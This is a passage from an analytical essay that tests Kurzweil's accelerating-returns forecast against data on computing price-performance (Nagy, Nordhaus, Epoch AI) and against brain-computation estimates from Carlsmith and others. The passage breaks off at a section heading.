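Ignoring correlated errors makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If a good design leads to several more, ten neighbouring points above the line may reflect one lucky breakthrough, but a test that assumes independent errors would treat them as ten separate pieces of evidence. Nagy and colleagues therefore modelled the correlation between two errors as exp(−|t − t′|/ρ), which falls as the time between them grows, and estimated ρ from the data. If ρ were five years, the correlation would be 0.82 for machines a year apart and 0.14 for machines ten years apart.

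To allow for a changing growth rate, they replaced the straight line with a family of curves:

y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Here y is performance, t is time, α and β set the level and the pace, and λ sets the shape. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes the plain exponential, y = e^(α + βt). Growth is slower than exponential when λ is positive and faster when λ is negative.

The derivative of the formula is dy/dt = βy^(1 − λ). When λ is negative, the exponent of y is above 1, which is the condition for a finite-time singularity. The doubling time is 0.693 × (1 + λ(α + βt))/β, so it changes by 0.693λ years every year. With λ at −0.05, for example, it would shrink by about four months per decade until it reached zero, when y would be infinite.

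In all six series, including MIPS per dollar, the best estimate of λ was below zero by a statistically significant amount, so Nagy and colleagues rejected the plain exponential for each. They didn't conclude that a singularity was coming, because the dates were far too uncertain for a useful estimate and they expected this kind of growth to break down first.

They also suggested why records might follow such a curve. If an innovation needs many separate advances, it is complete only when the last of them is ready. With enough independent advances, the probability distribution of the last one's arrival time usually approaches one of three standard forms. Combined with an assumption about how cost relates to the probability of having made the innovation by a given date, these forms lead to slower-than-exponential, exponential and faster-than-exponential growth. The argument could justify using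 this family of curves, but it gives no reason to expect acceleration because it allows all three kinds of growth.

Nagy and colleagues rejected a strict exponential, with one constant doubling time for the whole series, which doesn't necessarily conflict with looser descriptions of the same data. A doubling time that shrinks slowly over a century may look constant over any twenty years of it. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014), by Lila Rieber with Luke Muehlhauser, extended Koh and Magee's data on MIPS per dollar with newer processors and described the trend as still exponential. They used this data set because they couldn't find the sources for a later version of Kurzweil's chart, or tell whether he had adjusted it for inflation.

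Rieber and Muehlhauser think Kurzweil uses "exponential" very loosely. They trace his dispute with Ilkka Tuomi, a critic of claims about exponential trends in computing, to this habit. Tuomi had denied that growth was exponential in the strict sense, and Kurzweil answered as though Tuomi had called it linear.

### Comparing four curves

Nagy and colleagues fitted four curves to each series to see what might replace the plain exponential. The last column of the table gives the number of fitted parameters, including two that describe the size and correlation of the errors.

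| Curve | Formula for ln y | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain exponential | α + βt | 4 |
| Power function | (1/λ) ln(1 + λ(α + βt)) | 5 |
| Double exponential | ζ + e^(η + θt) | 5 |
| Two-piece exponential | slope β until year τ, then slope β + γ | 6 |

Kurzweil's fitted formula is a double exponential. The two-piece exponential appears on a logarithmic chart as two straight lines that meet at a break. Nagy and colleagues estimated the year of the break from the data, because someone who chooses the segments by hand can make the record seem to support almost any conclusion.

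A curve with more adjustable numbers can follow the data more closely even if it's the wrong curve. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) corrects for this with a penalty:

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of adjustable numbers, n is the number of data points, and L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the observed data are if the fitted curve is correct. Lower scores are better. With 30 data points, ln n is 3.4, so one more adjustable number improves the score only if it raises ln L by more than 1.7, which means making the data at least 5.5 times as probable. The Akaike information criterion, an alternative score with a smaller penalty for each adjustable number, gave similar results.

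The two-piece exponential scored better than the power function in all but one of the six series, transmission speed without cost. The double exponential scored worse than the power function in four of the six and came third overall. But the differences were much too small for Nagy and colleagues to rank the three curves with any confidence.

Of the curves compared, only the plain exponential was clearly worse. A likelihood ratio test, used to judge whether a better fit justifies the extra adjustable numbers, favoured the two-piece exponential over it in all six series. These results are probably somewhat less significant than they appear, because searching through every possible break year gives the two-piece curve extra chances to fit random variation. The negative values of λ are separate evidence against the plain exponential and do not involve such a search.

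The tests therefore support Kurzweil's claim that computation per dollar grew faster than exponentially over the long run, but they don't favor his particular curve over the alternatives.

### One break or continuous acceleration

Nordhaus's reading is the main alternative to smooth acceleration. He found a sharp break around the Second World War, when electronic computers began to replace mechanical calculators. The most likely year for the break is 1944, although the data can't distinguish it from neighbouring years. In the simplest version, computation per dollar barely improved before the war and has grown at a steady exponential rate ever since. Growth since 1945 has averaged 45 per cent a year, which means doubling every year and a half.

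Nordhaus also estimated growth decade by decade, and the results don't fit either account well. The table compares his estimates with the averages implied by Kurzweil's fitted formula, both as logarithmic growth rates.

| Period | Nordhaus: fall in cost (% a year) | Kurzweil's formula: growth per dollar (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6 | 23 (from 1900) |
| 1945–1955 | 45 | 31 |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5 | 35 |
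| 1965–1975 | 36 | 40 |
| 1975–1985 | 22 | 45 |
| 1985–1995 | 74 | 51 |
| After 1995 | 61 | 58 |

After the war, Nordhaus's rates fell by half over three decades and then more than tripled. Steady growth would have kept them near 45 per cent. Nordhaus couldn't explain the slowdown of the 1960s and 1970s. The acceleration around 1985 is almost as statistically significant as the one in 1945. But Kurzweil's formula requires the rate to rise in every decade, and it rose in only one of the five steps after the war.

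Nordhaus and Kurzweil disagree most about the years before 1945. Nordhaus's estimate of improvement in that period is indistinguishable from zero, while Kurzweil's formula implies a 25,000-fold improvement between 1900 and 1945. The case for a century of continuous acceleration depends heavily on this period, which has the worst data.

Some writers see no break in the long-term trend. In *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), the investor Steve Jurvetson argued that neither the Great Depression nor the world wars meaningfully changed it. Nagy and colleagues took no position on the history, and did not interpret the break as a technological revolution even where a two-piece curve fitted best.

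The data can't settle the matter, and the table shows why. The calculation treats Kurzweil's formula as if it were the exact history of the twentieth century. The table shows how closely other curves can follow the formula from 1900 to 2000, and what they predict if they continue unchanged.

| Curve | Largest gap from Kurzweil's formula, 1900–2000 | cps per $1,000 in 2023 | Year when $1,000 buys 10^16 cps |
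|---|---|---|---|
| Plain exponential | factor of 12 | 4 × 10^11 | 2053 |
| Two-piece exponential, break in 1957 | factor of 1.9 | 4 × 10^13 | 2035 |
| Kurzweil's double exponential | none | 10^16 | 2023 |
| Power function, infinite in 2039 | factor of 1.8 | 2 × 10^19 | 2017 |

Price-performance in Kurzweil's formula rises by a factor of more than 10^14 over the century, yet the two-piece exponential and the power function both stay within a factor of two of it. Estimates for a single early machine can differ by a factor of three, so real data could fit any of the three curves. By 2023, however, the two-piece exponential is below Kurzweil's forecast by a factor of about 260, and the power function is above it by a factor of more than 2,000.

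The curves diverge because their growth rates differ at the end of the data. After its break, a two-piece exponential grows at a constant rate, the average for its second segment. A double exponential is growing faster than that average by the end of the century and continues to accelerate, and the power function accelerates even faster.

Even if the trend has a break, the forecast depends on which period's growth rate is extended. If Kurzweil's value for 2000 grows at Nordhaus's average rate since 1945, $1,000 buys 10^16 cps in 2034. At Nordhaus's average rate since 1980, it buys that much in 2024, almost exactly when Kurzweil predicted.

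Nagy and colleagues warned against choosing a forecast by how well its curve fits the past. They had judged every curve on the same data used to fit it, and they called such in-sample comparisons unreliable even with a penalty for complexity. They expected the two-piece exponential, which usually scored best, to predict poorly, because a trend that has changed once without any deeper explanation could change again. The double exponential came third, but they allowed that it might predict best. A better test is to fit a curve to the early part of a series and compare it with the later part. Machines sold since 2001 provide such a test of the curve Kurzweil published that year.

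## Growth since 2000 compared with the forecast

In the introduction to *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power, after inflation, as it did in 2005, when his earlier book came out. The accompanying chart ends in 2023. Over those eighteen years, the power of 10 in his published formula rises from 10.69 to 16.03, which means growth by a factor of 10^5.34, or about 220,000. By Kurzweil's own count, growth since 2005 fell short of the formula by a factor of about 20.

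The same arithmetic gives the growth that the other curves for the twentieth century imply if they continue unchanged.

| Curve | Growth in computation per dollar, 2005–2023 |
|---|---|
| Plain exponential | about 400 times |
| Two-piece exponential, break in 1957 | about 3,000 times |
| Kurzweil's double exponential | about 220,000 times |
| Power function, infinite in 2039 | more than 100 million times |
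| Growth Kurzweil reported in 2024 | about 11,200 times |

Kurzweil's figure is within a factor of four of the prediction from the two-piece exponential, which Nagy and colleagues had expected to predict poorly. A single comparison with one person's data can't establish which curve is right, but it is evidence against both of the curves that keep accelerating.

Growth fell short of the forecast only partly because it stopped accelerating. In 2005 the formula's doubling time was just under fourteen months. If it had stayed there, a dollar in 2023 would have bought about 60,000 times as much computation as in 2005, which is still five times Kurzweil's figure. He now gives a doubling time of about sixteen months, which is the formula's value for about 1991.

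### The straight line in the 2024 chart

Kurzweil describes the trend in his new chart as "long-term exponential growth" that appears as a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale. This is plain exponential growth, whereas the curve he published in 2001 would bend upward on the same scale.

His other growth figures can be checked in the same way. Kurzweil's 2005 appendix has a rule for turning two measurements of price-performance into a yearly growth factor, G:

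G = 10^((log Sc − log Sp)/(Yc − Yp))

Here Sc and Sp are the calculations per second that $1,000 buys in a current year, Yc, and a previous year, Yp. An 11,200-fold increase over eighteen years gives a G of about 1.68, or growth of 68 per cent a year, whereas the formula gives 98 per cent. The table converts three figures from the 2024 book into doubling times and compares them with the formula's averages for the same years.

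| Period | Growth reported by Kurzweil | Doubling time (months) | Formula's doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–2023 | 1.6 trillion times | 19 | 16 |
| 1969–2016 | 2.8 billion times | 18 | 16 |
| 2005–2023 | 11,200 times | 16 | 12 |

These figures show some acceleration. Dividing the first figure by the last gives the growth from 1959 to 2005, a doubling every 20 months, compared with every 16 months afterwards. But the result depends on the choice of years, because record-setting machines arrive in bursts. *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a blog review of the book, points out that the chart is flat from 1978 to 1988 and that the trend took another five or six years to catch up. The reviewer's straight line, from the second machine on the chart to the second-last, gives 52 doublings in 80 years, or one every 18.4 months.

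The new chart begins in 1939, whereas the old one began in 1900. Kurzweil explains that programmable computers are easier to compare, and says that approximate figures for electromechanical machines extend the trend back to at least the 1880s. That claim is hard to reconcile with his earlier account, in which price-performance doubled only every three years between 1910 and 1950. Leaving out most of those slow early decades makes the new chart look straighter.

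Kurzweil doesn't seem to have explicitly withdrawn the double exponential. For the fifteenth anniversary of his 2005 book, he included a supplement on the mathematics of the law of accelerating returns in *3 essays on the technological future*. In a later TED talk, reproduced under the heading *in the past 85 years, computing power has increased*, he said that his 45 years of tracking computation showed "exponential growth". In the 2024 introduction, he still credits the law and writes that the world entered the "sharply steepening part of the exponential curve" in the early 2020s. A plain exponential has no such part and looks steeper at the end only on a non-logarithmic chart.

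### Slower growth in graphics chips

Kurzweil selected the machines in his series himself. In 2022 the research institute Epoch AI used a much larger sample of 470 graphics processing units (GPUs) released between 2006 and 2021. GPUs do many simple calculations at once. Manufacturers developed them to draw images, and AI researchers adopted them because neural networks need the same kind of arithmetic. Epoch AI divided each chip's peak speed on 32-bit numbers by its price.

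Across all 470 chips, price-performance doubled every 2.46 years (95 per cent confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72). For 26 chips used in notable machine-learning research, it doubled every 2.07 years, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Epoch AI suspected that the rate was faster because laboratories had moved to better chips over time. Among the chips with the best price-performance in each month, it doubled every 2.95 years.

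At these rates, computation per dollar would grow by a factor of 70 to 400 over eighteen years. Only the top of that range reaches the plain exponential, the slowest curve in the comparison above. The slow growth among the best chips counts especially against Kurzweil's forecast. He also plots the best machines of their day, so his choice of machines can't explain why his series rises faster.

Other data from the period also show a slowdown. AI Impacts' *recent trend in the cost of computing* put the doubling time at 3.7 years up to early 2017, measured at the 95th percentile of price-performance. In a comment on *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a forum post defending the double exponential, a former chip designer used Wikipedia's list of low-cost machines and found that a hundredfold improvement took six years from 1997, nine years from 2003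 and eleven years from 2012. The implied doubling time rose from 11 months to 16 and then 20, whereas the formula predicts that it should shrink.

The post adds one machine to Kurzweil's original chart, a $270 AMD graphics card from 2023, and describes the trend as unbroken. The card does about 8 × 10^13 operations per second per $1,000. The formula's value for 2023 is about 135 times higher, and the card matches its value for 2016. This gap of about two powers of ten is easy to overlook on a chart that covers more than twenty.

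Growth has been faster since mid-2024. In a 2026 analysis, Epoch AI combined sales and price estimates for 24 AI chips. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, it divided the total computing performance of the chips sold by the total amount buyers spent on them. The resulting average price-performance grew by 49 per cent a year (90 per cent confidence interval 36 to 66 per cent), doubling every 1.7 years.

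The growth was very uneven. Until mid-2024 it was only 6 per cent a year, while buyers spent most of their money on Nvidia's H100 and related chips. Then Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, took over the market, and average price-performance roughly doubled in a year. A dollar spent in 2024 bought 23 per cent more computing power than in 2023, and a dollar spent in 2025 bought 91 per cent more than in 2024. Three years that include one such jump are weak evidence of the long-term rate. Comparing chips over a longer period, Epoch AI found that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 from 2016, which also implies a doubling roughly every 1.7 years.

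The table puts the different estimates on one scale.

| Estimate | Period | Growth (% a year) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's formula | 2005–2023 | 98 | 1.0 |
| Kurzweil, 2024 book | 2005–2023 | 68 | 1.3 |
| Epoch AI, AI chips sold | 2023–2025 | 49 | 1.7 |
| Epoch AI, GPUs used in machine learning | 2006–2021 | 40 | 2.1 |
| Epoch AI, all GPUs | 2006–2021 | 33 | 2.5 |
| Epoch AI, best GPU each month | 2006–2021 | 26 | 2.95 |
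| AI Impacts, 95th percentile | to early 2017 | 21 | 3.7 |

None of these estimates reaches the formula's rate. The sales analysis ends in December 2025 because later sales figures were incomplete, so it can't show whether chip prices rose or fell in 2026.

### Why Kurzweil's series rises faster

Epoch AI's average for all GPUs would give about 160-fold growth in eighteen years, roughly one-seventieth of Kurzweil's 11,200-fold. The two series cover different devices, use different number formats and treat prices differently.

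Price-performance depends heavily on the number format. According to figures quoted in the discussion under *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, Nvidia's H100 does about 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second in its general-purpose circuits. Its matrix units, which do little except multiply grids of numbers, reach 3,958 trillion with 8-bit numbers. Half of that speed depends on sparsity, which means skipping calculations where the network's designers have set numbers to zero. The same chip at the same price can therefore have price-performance figures that differ by a factor of almost 60. For the RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, the factor is 16.

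A change of number format affects the trend only if old and new machines are rated differently. Kurzweil's chart probably has this problem. The review of his book identifies the last two machines as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips designed for neural networks. One such chip, the TPU v5e, has an advertised speed of 393 trillion operations per second on 8-bit whole numbers. Earlier computers on the chart did general-purpose arithmetic, usually with longer numbers.

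Epoch AI's 2022 study avoided the problem by using only 32-bit speeds. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) does the same with more recent Epoch AI data, and warns that modern AI training may run faster than the chart suggests because it uses numbers with fewer bits. In its analysis of chip sales, Epoch AI instead multiplied each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so an 8-bit operation counts for a quarter of a 32-bit one. This reduces the H100's factor of almost 60 to about 15, and the remaining factor comes from the matrix units and sparsity.

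It seems reasonable to judge Kurzweil's forecast by 8-bit speeds, because it assumed from the start that machines would do simple neural-network calculations. Those speeds are less suitable for a curve fitted to general-purpose computers, since much of its apparent growth after 2005 would come from a change in what counts as a calculation. The formula is off on either basis, by a factor of about 20 with Kurzweil's own figures and by more than 1,000 with Epoch AI's 32-bit average.

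Prices are another source of disagreement. For years Google rented out its TPUs without selling them, so anyone who wants to put one on Kurzweil's chart must estimate a purchase price. TweakTown's *Google's new Cloud TPU v5p chip for AI training* gives the rent for a TPU v5e as $1.20 an hour. The forum post defending the double exponential values the same chip at $4,730, which is less than six months of continuous rent. A 2018 estimate in AI Impacts' *Hardware and AI Timelines* implies a price equal to three years' rent, because it gives about a billion operations per second per dollar for a TPU that performed 180 trillion operations per second and rented for $6.50 an hour. On that basis, a TPU v5e would cost about $31,500, and its price-performance would fall almost sevenfold.

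Rent also pays for electricity, buildings and the owner's profit. AI Impacts estimated that in 2015 cloud computing was about a hundred times as expensive as other ways of obtaining computing power. A series that switches from purchased machines to rented ones could therefore understate or exaggerate progress, depending on how its author converts the rent.

Epoch AI prices TPUs at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and acknowledges that this favours them over Nvidia's chips, whose prices include a large profit margin. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e offered about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 in late 2025. When the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis tested Google's newer TPUv7 on real AI workloads, it found an advantage of up to 50 per cent over two Nvidia Blackwell chips. The two results don't contradict each other, because the chips and cost measures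 differ, but peak speeds on paper can exaggerate the performance a buyer gets.

Together, differences in format and price are large enough to account for the whole 70-fold gap between the two series, so both can be accurate for what they measure.

### Heat, parallel chips and shorter numbers

For decades, smaller transistors brought two benefits at once. More of them fitted on a chip, and each could switch faster. The second benefit ended around 2005 because of heat. The power a transistor uses while switching is roughly

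P = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (the electric charge it stores per volt), V the voltage and f the switching frequency. Suppose engineers shrink every length to 0.7 of its former size. Capacitance and voltage also fall to 0.7, and the frequency can rise by a factor of 1.4. The power per transistor then falls by half. Twice as many transistors fit into the same area, so the chip produces no more heat than before. Engineers call this Dennard scaling.

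Dennard scaling stopped working when manufacturers could no longer reduce the voltage, because transistors at very low voltages leak too much current. If voltage stays the same while capacitance falls to 0.7 times its previous value and clock speed rises to 1.4 times, each transistor uses about as much power as before, so a chip with twice as many transistors produces about twice as much heat. Manufacturers responded by holding clock speeds roughly steady.

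If a new generation of chips arrives every two years with twice the transistors running at 1.4 times the speed, computing power grows 2.8 times per generation, which is a doubling every 16 months. Without the increase in speed, it doubles every two years. This rough calculation leaves out better designs and lower prices, but the change is about the size of the slowdown in the GPU data. Energy efficiency also improved more slowly. According to AI Impacts, performance per watt doubled about every 1.5 years between 1945 and 2000, but only every 2.5 years by 2015. Chip factories also became more expensive with each generation, which cancelled part of the saving from smaller transistors.

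Growth continued largely because designers used the extra transistors in parallel. A GPU has thousands of simple arithmetic units that work at the same time, rather than one very fast processor. This design speeds up only problems that divide into many independent pieces. Neural networks divide very well, but many ordinary programs don't, so the price-performance of the best AI chips is no longer representative of computing in general.

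Using shorter numbers brought another large gain. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers by the method taught at school takes 32 × 32 = 1,024 one-bit multiplications, while multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes 64. An 8-bit multiplier is much smaller, so designers can fit many more on a chip. The chip can also move more numbers through the same wiring and memory. Neural networks tolerate the loss of precision because their results depend on the sum of many small contributions.

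This source of growth will run out. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, and only two more are possible before each number is a single bit. Designers can also add matrix units only once, though they can keep improving them. If these gains account for much of Kurzweil's sixteen-month doubling time, the underlying hardware has improved more slowly and his trend will be difficult to sustain.

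### S-curves and the sixth paradigm

Critics had predicted a slowdown from the start. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard AI textbook, observe that improvement in any one technology tends to level off in an S-curve. The encyclopedia article *Technological singularity* cites this as an objection to runaway progress. *Singularity draft review* (2005), on the group blog Crooked Timber, applied the argument to chips. If the trend at that time continued, transistors would be smaller than atoms within about fifteen years, which didn't appear feasible. The industry had plans for only two or three more generations, enough for perhaps a hundredfold increase in computing power.

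The review reported Kurzweil's usual answer that a new paradigm would take over, in this case computing based on quantum effects. A later version, Crooked Timber's *Singularity review repost* (2012), adds that he accepted physical limits on computing power but didn't think they would prevent the Singularity. It also cites Gordon Moore's remark that industry plans had never covered more than two or three generations. A short plan is therefore weak evidence that progress is about to end.

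Progress didn't end, so Kurzweil was right to dismiss that part of the objection. But a hundredfold increase was a reasonable guess for 32-bit arithmetic per dollar, since Epoch AI's rates imply growth of 70 to 400 times in eighteen years. If Kurzweil's count of 11,200 times is right, however, the critics were much too pessimistic.

The forum post applies the S-curve argument in the opposite direction. It argues that studies of GPUs find doubling times above two years because they cover only one paradigm, whose growth is bound to level off. It describes the slow years since 2005 as a lull before the next technology arrives, and argues that ten-year forecasts made with a plain exponential during the past century would have been consistently too low.

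That last claim was false for the years after 2005. A plain exponential at the formula's 2005 rate would have overshot even Kurzweil's figure for 2023 by a factor of five. The argument also makes the double exponential hard to test, since a supporter can attribute any slowdown to the gap between two paradigms. It can be tested only if the forecast includes a date for the next paradigm. Kurzweil gave such a date, since he expected the integrated circuit to last until 2019 at the latest and three-dimensional circuits to follow.

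Three-dimensional circuits have only partly arrived. Flash memory chips have well over a hundred layers of storage cells, and AI processors sit next to stacks of memory chips. Some manufacturers also stack one finished processor chip on another. But the transistors that do calculations still mostly lie in a single layer on each chip. The GPUs and TPUs at the end of Kurzweil's chart are integrated circuits with a different layout, so they belong to his fifth paradigm, not the sixth.

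Stacking may also help less than Kurzweil hoped. One critic in the forum discussion pointed out that extra layers don't make each transistor more efficient. A chip with ten layers of working transistors produces about ten times the heat but has hardly any more surface to lose it through, so most of the transistors would have to be switched off most of the time. This is much less of a problem for memory, where most cells are idle at any moment, which may explain why memory makers adopted stacking first.

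The post replies that price-performance can improve without better chips if existing chips get cheaper. Another commenter noted that Nvidia had an operating income of $33 billion on revenue of $61 billion in the year to January 2024. If it had cut prices enough to give up all of that profit, its customers would have received about twice as much computation per dollar. AMD, which made the cheap card in the post, earned only $0.4 billion on revenue of $23 billion, so it had almost no room to cut prices. But a company can give up its profit only once, and a single doubling equals about a year of growth on Kurzweil's curve.

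The post suggests that price-performance could improve about a thousandfold between 2023 and 2030 if the acceleration continues, compared with tenfold on a plain exponential. The thousandfold figure is a rough reading from a chart, and Kurzweil's formula gives about 260-fold for a technology already on the curve. If price-performance was on the curve in 2005 and has since fallen behind by a factor of 20, it would have to improve more than 5,000-fold between 2023 and 2030 to catch up, which means doubling every seven months.

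## Brain estimates that count neurons, synapses and spikes

The other half of Kurzweil's forecast is the brain's computing power. The usual way to estimate it is to count the brain's signals and assign a cost to each:

operations per second = neurons × synapses per neuron × events per synapse per second × operations per event

An event is usually the arrival of a spike at a synapse. Biologists can measure the first three factors, at least roughly. The fourth depends on how much arithmetic the estimator thinks a computer needs to reproduce the effect of one event.

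*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) collects many versions of this calculation. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. The table shows five of the estimates he lists, by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Kurzweil and the physicist Max Tegmark.

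| Estimate | Synapses | Events per synapse per second | Result (per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10^15 | 10 | 10^16 operations |
| Freitas, 1996 | 10^13 | 10 | 10^14 bits, or about 10^12 operations on 64-bit numbers |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | about 10^17 operations, at 5 bits per signal |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^14 | 200 | 2 × 10^16 calculations |
| Tegmark, 2017 | 10^15 | 1 | 10^15 operations |

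The estimates span five powers of ten, mostly because they use different synapse counts and firing rates. Their reasoning is nearly identical, so a flaw in the method would affect them all, and agreement between two of them is weak support for either.

### Kurzweil's two calculations

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil multiplied 10^11 neurons by 10^3 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. The product is 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, which he called "conservatively high".

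The 200 is the maximum number of events per second that a connection could handle, not a measured firing rate. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil explained a similar calculation by saying that a connection takes about five milliseconds to reset, which allows 200 events per second. Multiplying this maximum by the number of connections gives the activity of a brain in which every synapse works at full speed all the time, which doesn't happen in any real brain.

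His higher figure, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, has a fourth factor:

10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections × 10^2 transactions per second × 10^3 calculations per transaction = 10^19 calculations per second

Kurzweil assumes a thousand calculations per transaction to account for the nonlinearities in each neuron and connection. A response is nonlinear when the effect of two inputs together differs from the sum of their separate effects. Without this factor of a thousand, the product is 10^16, which matches his estimate for functional simulation, although he based that estimate on what whole brain regions do. The assumed number of calculations per transaction therefore explains the whole numerical gap between his two estimates.

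On Kurzweil's fitted curve, $1,000 buys 10^19 calculations per second in about 2032, nine years after it buys 10^16. The same thousandfold increase takes 13 years at the sixteen-month doubling time in his 2024 book, and 25 years at the doubling time of two and a half years that Epoch AI found for graphics chips.

### Current counts and firing rates

The number of neurons is the best known of the factors. Azevedo and colleagues (2009), whom Carlsmith cites, counted 86 billion in the adult male brain, give or take 8 billion, which is close to Kurzweil's figure of 100 billion.

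Synapses are harder to count because they start to decay soon after death and are less than a thousandth of a millimetre across, so researchers need an electron microscope to see them. Most estimates fall between 1,000 and 10,000 per neuron, or 10^14 to 10^15 in the whole brain. AI Impacts suggests 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14, about two or three times Kurzweil's total.

The average firing rate differs far more from his assumption. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but most rates recorded in living animals are between 0.01 and 10. Even these may be too high, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90 per cent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so rarely that ordinary recordings could miss them.

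The brain's limited energy supply restricts how often neurons can spike, which provides a separate check on estimates of firing rates. Lennie (2003) calculated that the human cortex has enough energy for an average of about 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, or 0.94 on assumptions that all understate the energy used per spike. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 would take more than the whole body does. AI Impacts estimated 0.1 to 2 spikes per second from several kinds of evidence.

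The next table starts from Kurzweil's 2001 calculation and replaces one factor at a time. It keeps his assumption of one calculation per event.

| Change to Kurzweil's calculation | Calculations per second | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10^16 | |
| 86 billion neurons | 1.7 × 10^16 | 14 per cent lower |
| 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses in total | 4 to 6 × 10^16 | 2 to 3 times higher |
| 0.1 to 2 events per synapse per second | 10^13 to 2 × 10^14 | 100 to 2,000 times lower |
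| Current synapse count and firing rate together | 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 | 30 to 1,100 times lower |

Of the three measurable factors, the firing rate matters by far the most. With current figures, Kurzweil's method gives a range around 10^14, the number Moravec reached by scaling up from the retina. This correction makes the forecast easier to meet, because a brain figure 30 or more times lower would more than make up for the shortfall in price-performance, which is 20-fold by Kurzweil's own count.

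That conclusion holds only if one calculation per event is enough. Kurzweil allowed a thousand calculations per event for a detailed simulation, and other researchers have proposed models that imply far more.

### How much computation would be enough

Carlsmith examined this fourth factor more thoroughly than the earlier estimators had. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task that a human brain can do, given the right software. That software might be very hard to create, and he did not try to estimate how hard.

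He compared the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. Studying the steel bridge may show how many bricks would certainly be enough, but not the fewest that would work, since someone might find a better design. It also makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to. Similarly, a computer might need far fewer operations than a model of the brain does.

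Carlsmith used four methods and gave the most weight to the one that counts the brain's mechanisms. It has three parts:

total FLOP/s = ordinary signalling between neurons + learning + other kinds of signalling

Ordinary signalling begins when spikes arrive at synapses. He assumed 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 spike arrivals per second. In the simplest model, each arrival raises or lowers the receiving neuron's membrane voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. A computer can reproduce each change with one addition.

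The addition needn't be precise. Estimates of the information in a synapse's strength range from a quarter of a bit to about five bits, and Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit numbers would be adequate. This supports comparing his estimates with the 8-bit speeds of modern chips.

One addition per spike may still be too little, because the effect of a real spike rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and the spike's timing can affect whether the receiving neuron fires. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed at least 40 operations per spike to account for this. Carlsmith set his upper figure at 100 to leave some margin, so his range for synapses is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

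The computer must also calculate when each neuron fires, which can take about as much computation as the synapses do. There are at least a thousand times as many synapses as neurons, but a synapse in his model has to be updated only when a spike arrives, perhaps once a second, whereas a simulation may have to update each neuron a thousand times a second or more. The table shows three models of a neuron, scaled up to 10^11 neurons.

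| Model of a neuron | Operations per update | Time between updates | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | 1 | 10 milliseconds | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model | 13 | 1 millisecond | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model | 120 | 0.1 milliseconds | 10^17 |

The simple unit outputs the sum of its inputs, or zero if the sum is negative. Eugene Izhikevich's model uses two equations to imitate the firing patterns of real neurons. The Hodgkin–Huxley model describes the flow of charged atoms through the cell membrane. Carlsmith thought this last model was more detailed than necessary to match what the brain can do, and that many computational neuroscientists would agree.

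### Allowances for learning and other signals

An estimate meant to cover every task a brain can do must include learning new ones. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 operations for learning per spike at a synapse. A Hebbian rule, which changes the strength of a synapse according to the activity on both sides of it, takes about three to five operations per update. Gradient descent, the standard way of training artificial networks, takes about twice as many operations as running the network without learning. A more elaborate model by Benna and Fusi (2016) gives each synapse several interacting variables, so that new memories don't erase old ones, and may multiply the number of operations by 2 to 30.

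Some of the physical changes behind learning are also slow. In adult mice, only 3 to 5 per cent of dendritic spines, the small bumps that carry many synapses, appeared or disappeared over two weeks. Even if each change took a lot of arithmetic, these changes would add little to the arithmetic needed to handle 10^13 or more spikes every second.

Carlsmith regarded learning as one of the largest uncertainties in the estimate. Neuroscientists have no agreed model of how the brain learns. One of the experts he consulted, Konrad Kording, suggested that it might adjust ion channels, the gates in the cell membrane, as well as synapses. Neurons have many more channels than synapses, so learning could require much more computation.

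The brain also has other means of signalling, some of which clearly affect behaviour. In zebrafish, for example, astrocytes accumulate evidence that the animal's current actions are failing and then trigger a change in behaviour. Astrocytes are a type of glia, cells long thought only to support neurons. The brain has about as many glia as neurons, not ten times as many, as was once believed, and by one estimate a non-neuronal cell uses only 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron. If each glial cell took as much computation as a neuron, the total would roughly double, which is a small change compared with the other uncertainties.

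Neuropeptides, which spread through the fluid between cells, are slow and relatively rare. A nerve ending may fire about 400 times before it releases a single packet of them. Direct electrical connections between neurons are harder to dismiss because they pass signals continuously. A simulation might have to update them at every step, and they could account for most of the computation unless they are about a thousand times rarer than ordinary synapses. Carlsmith left them out mainly because experts treat their role as minor.

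### Carlsmith's range and probabilities

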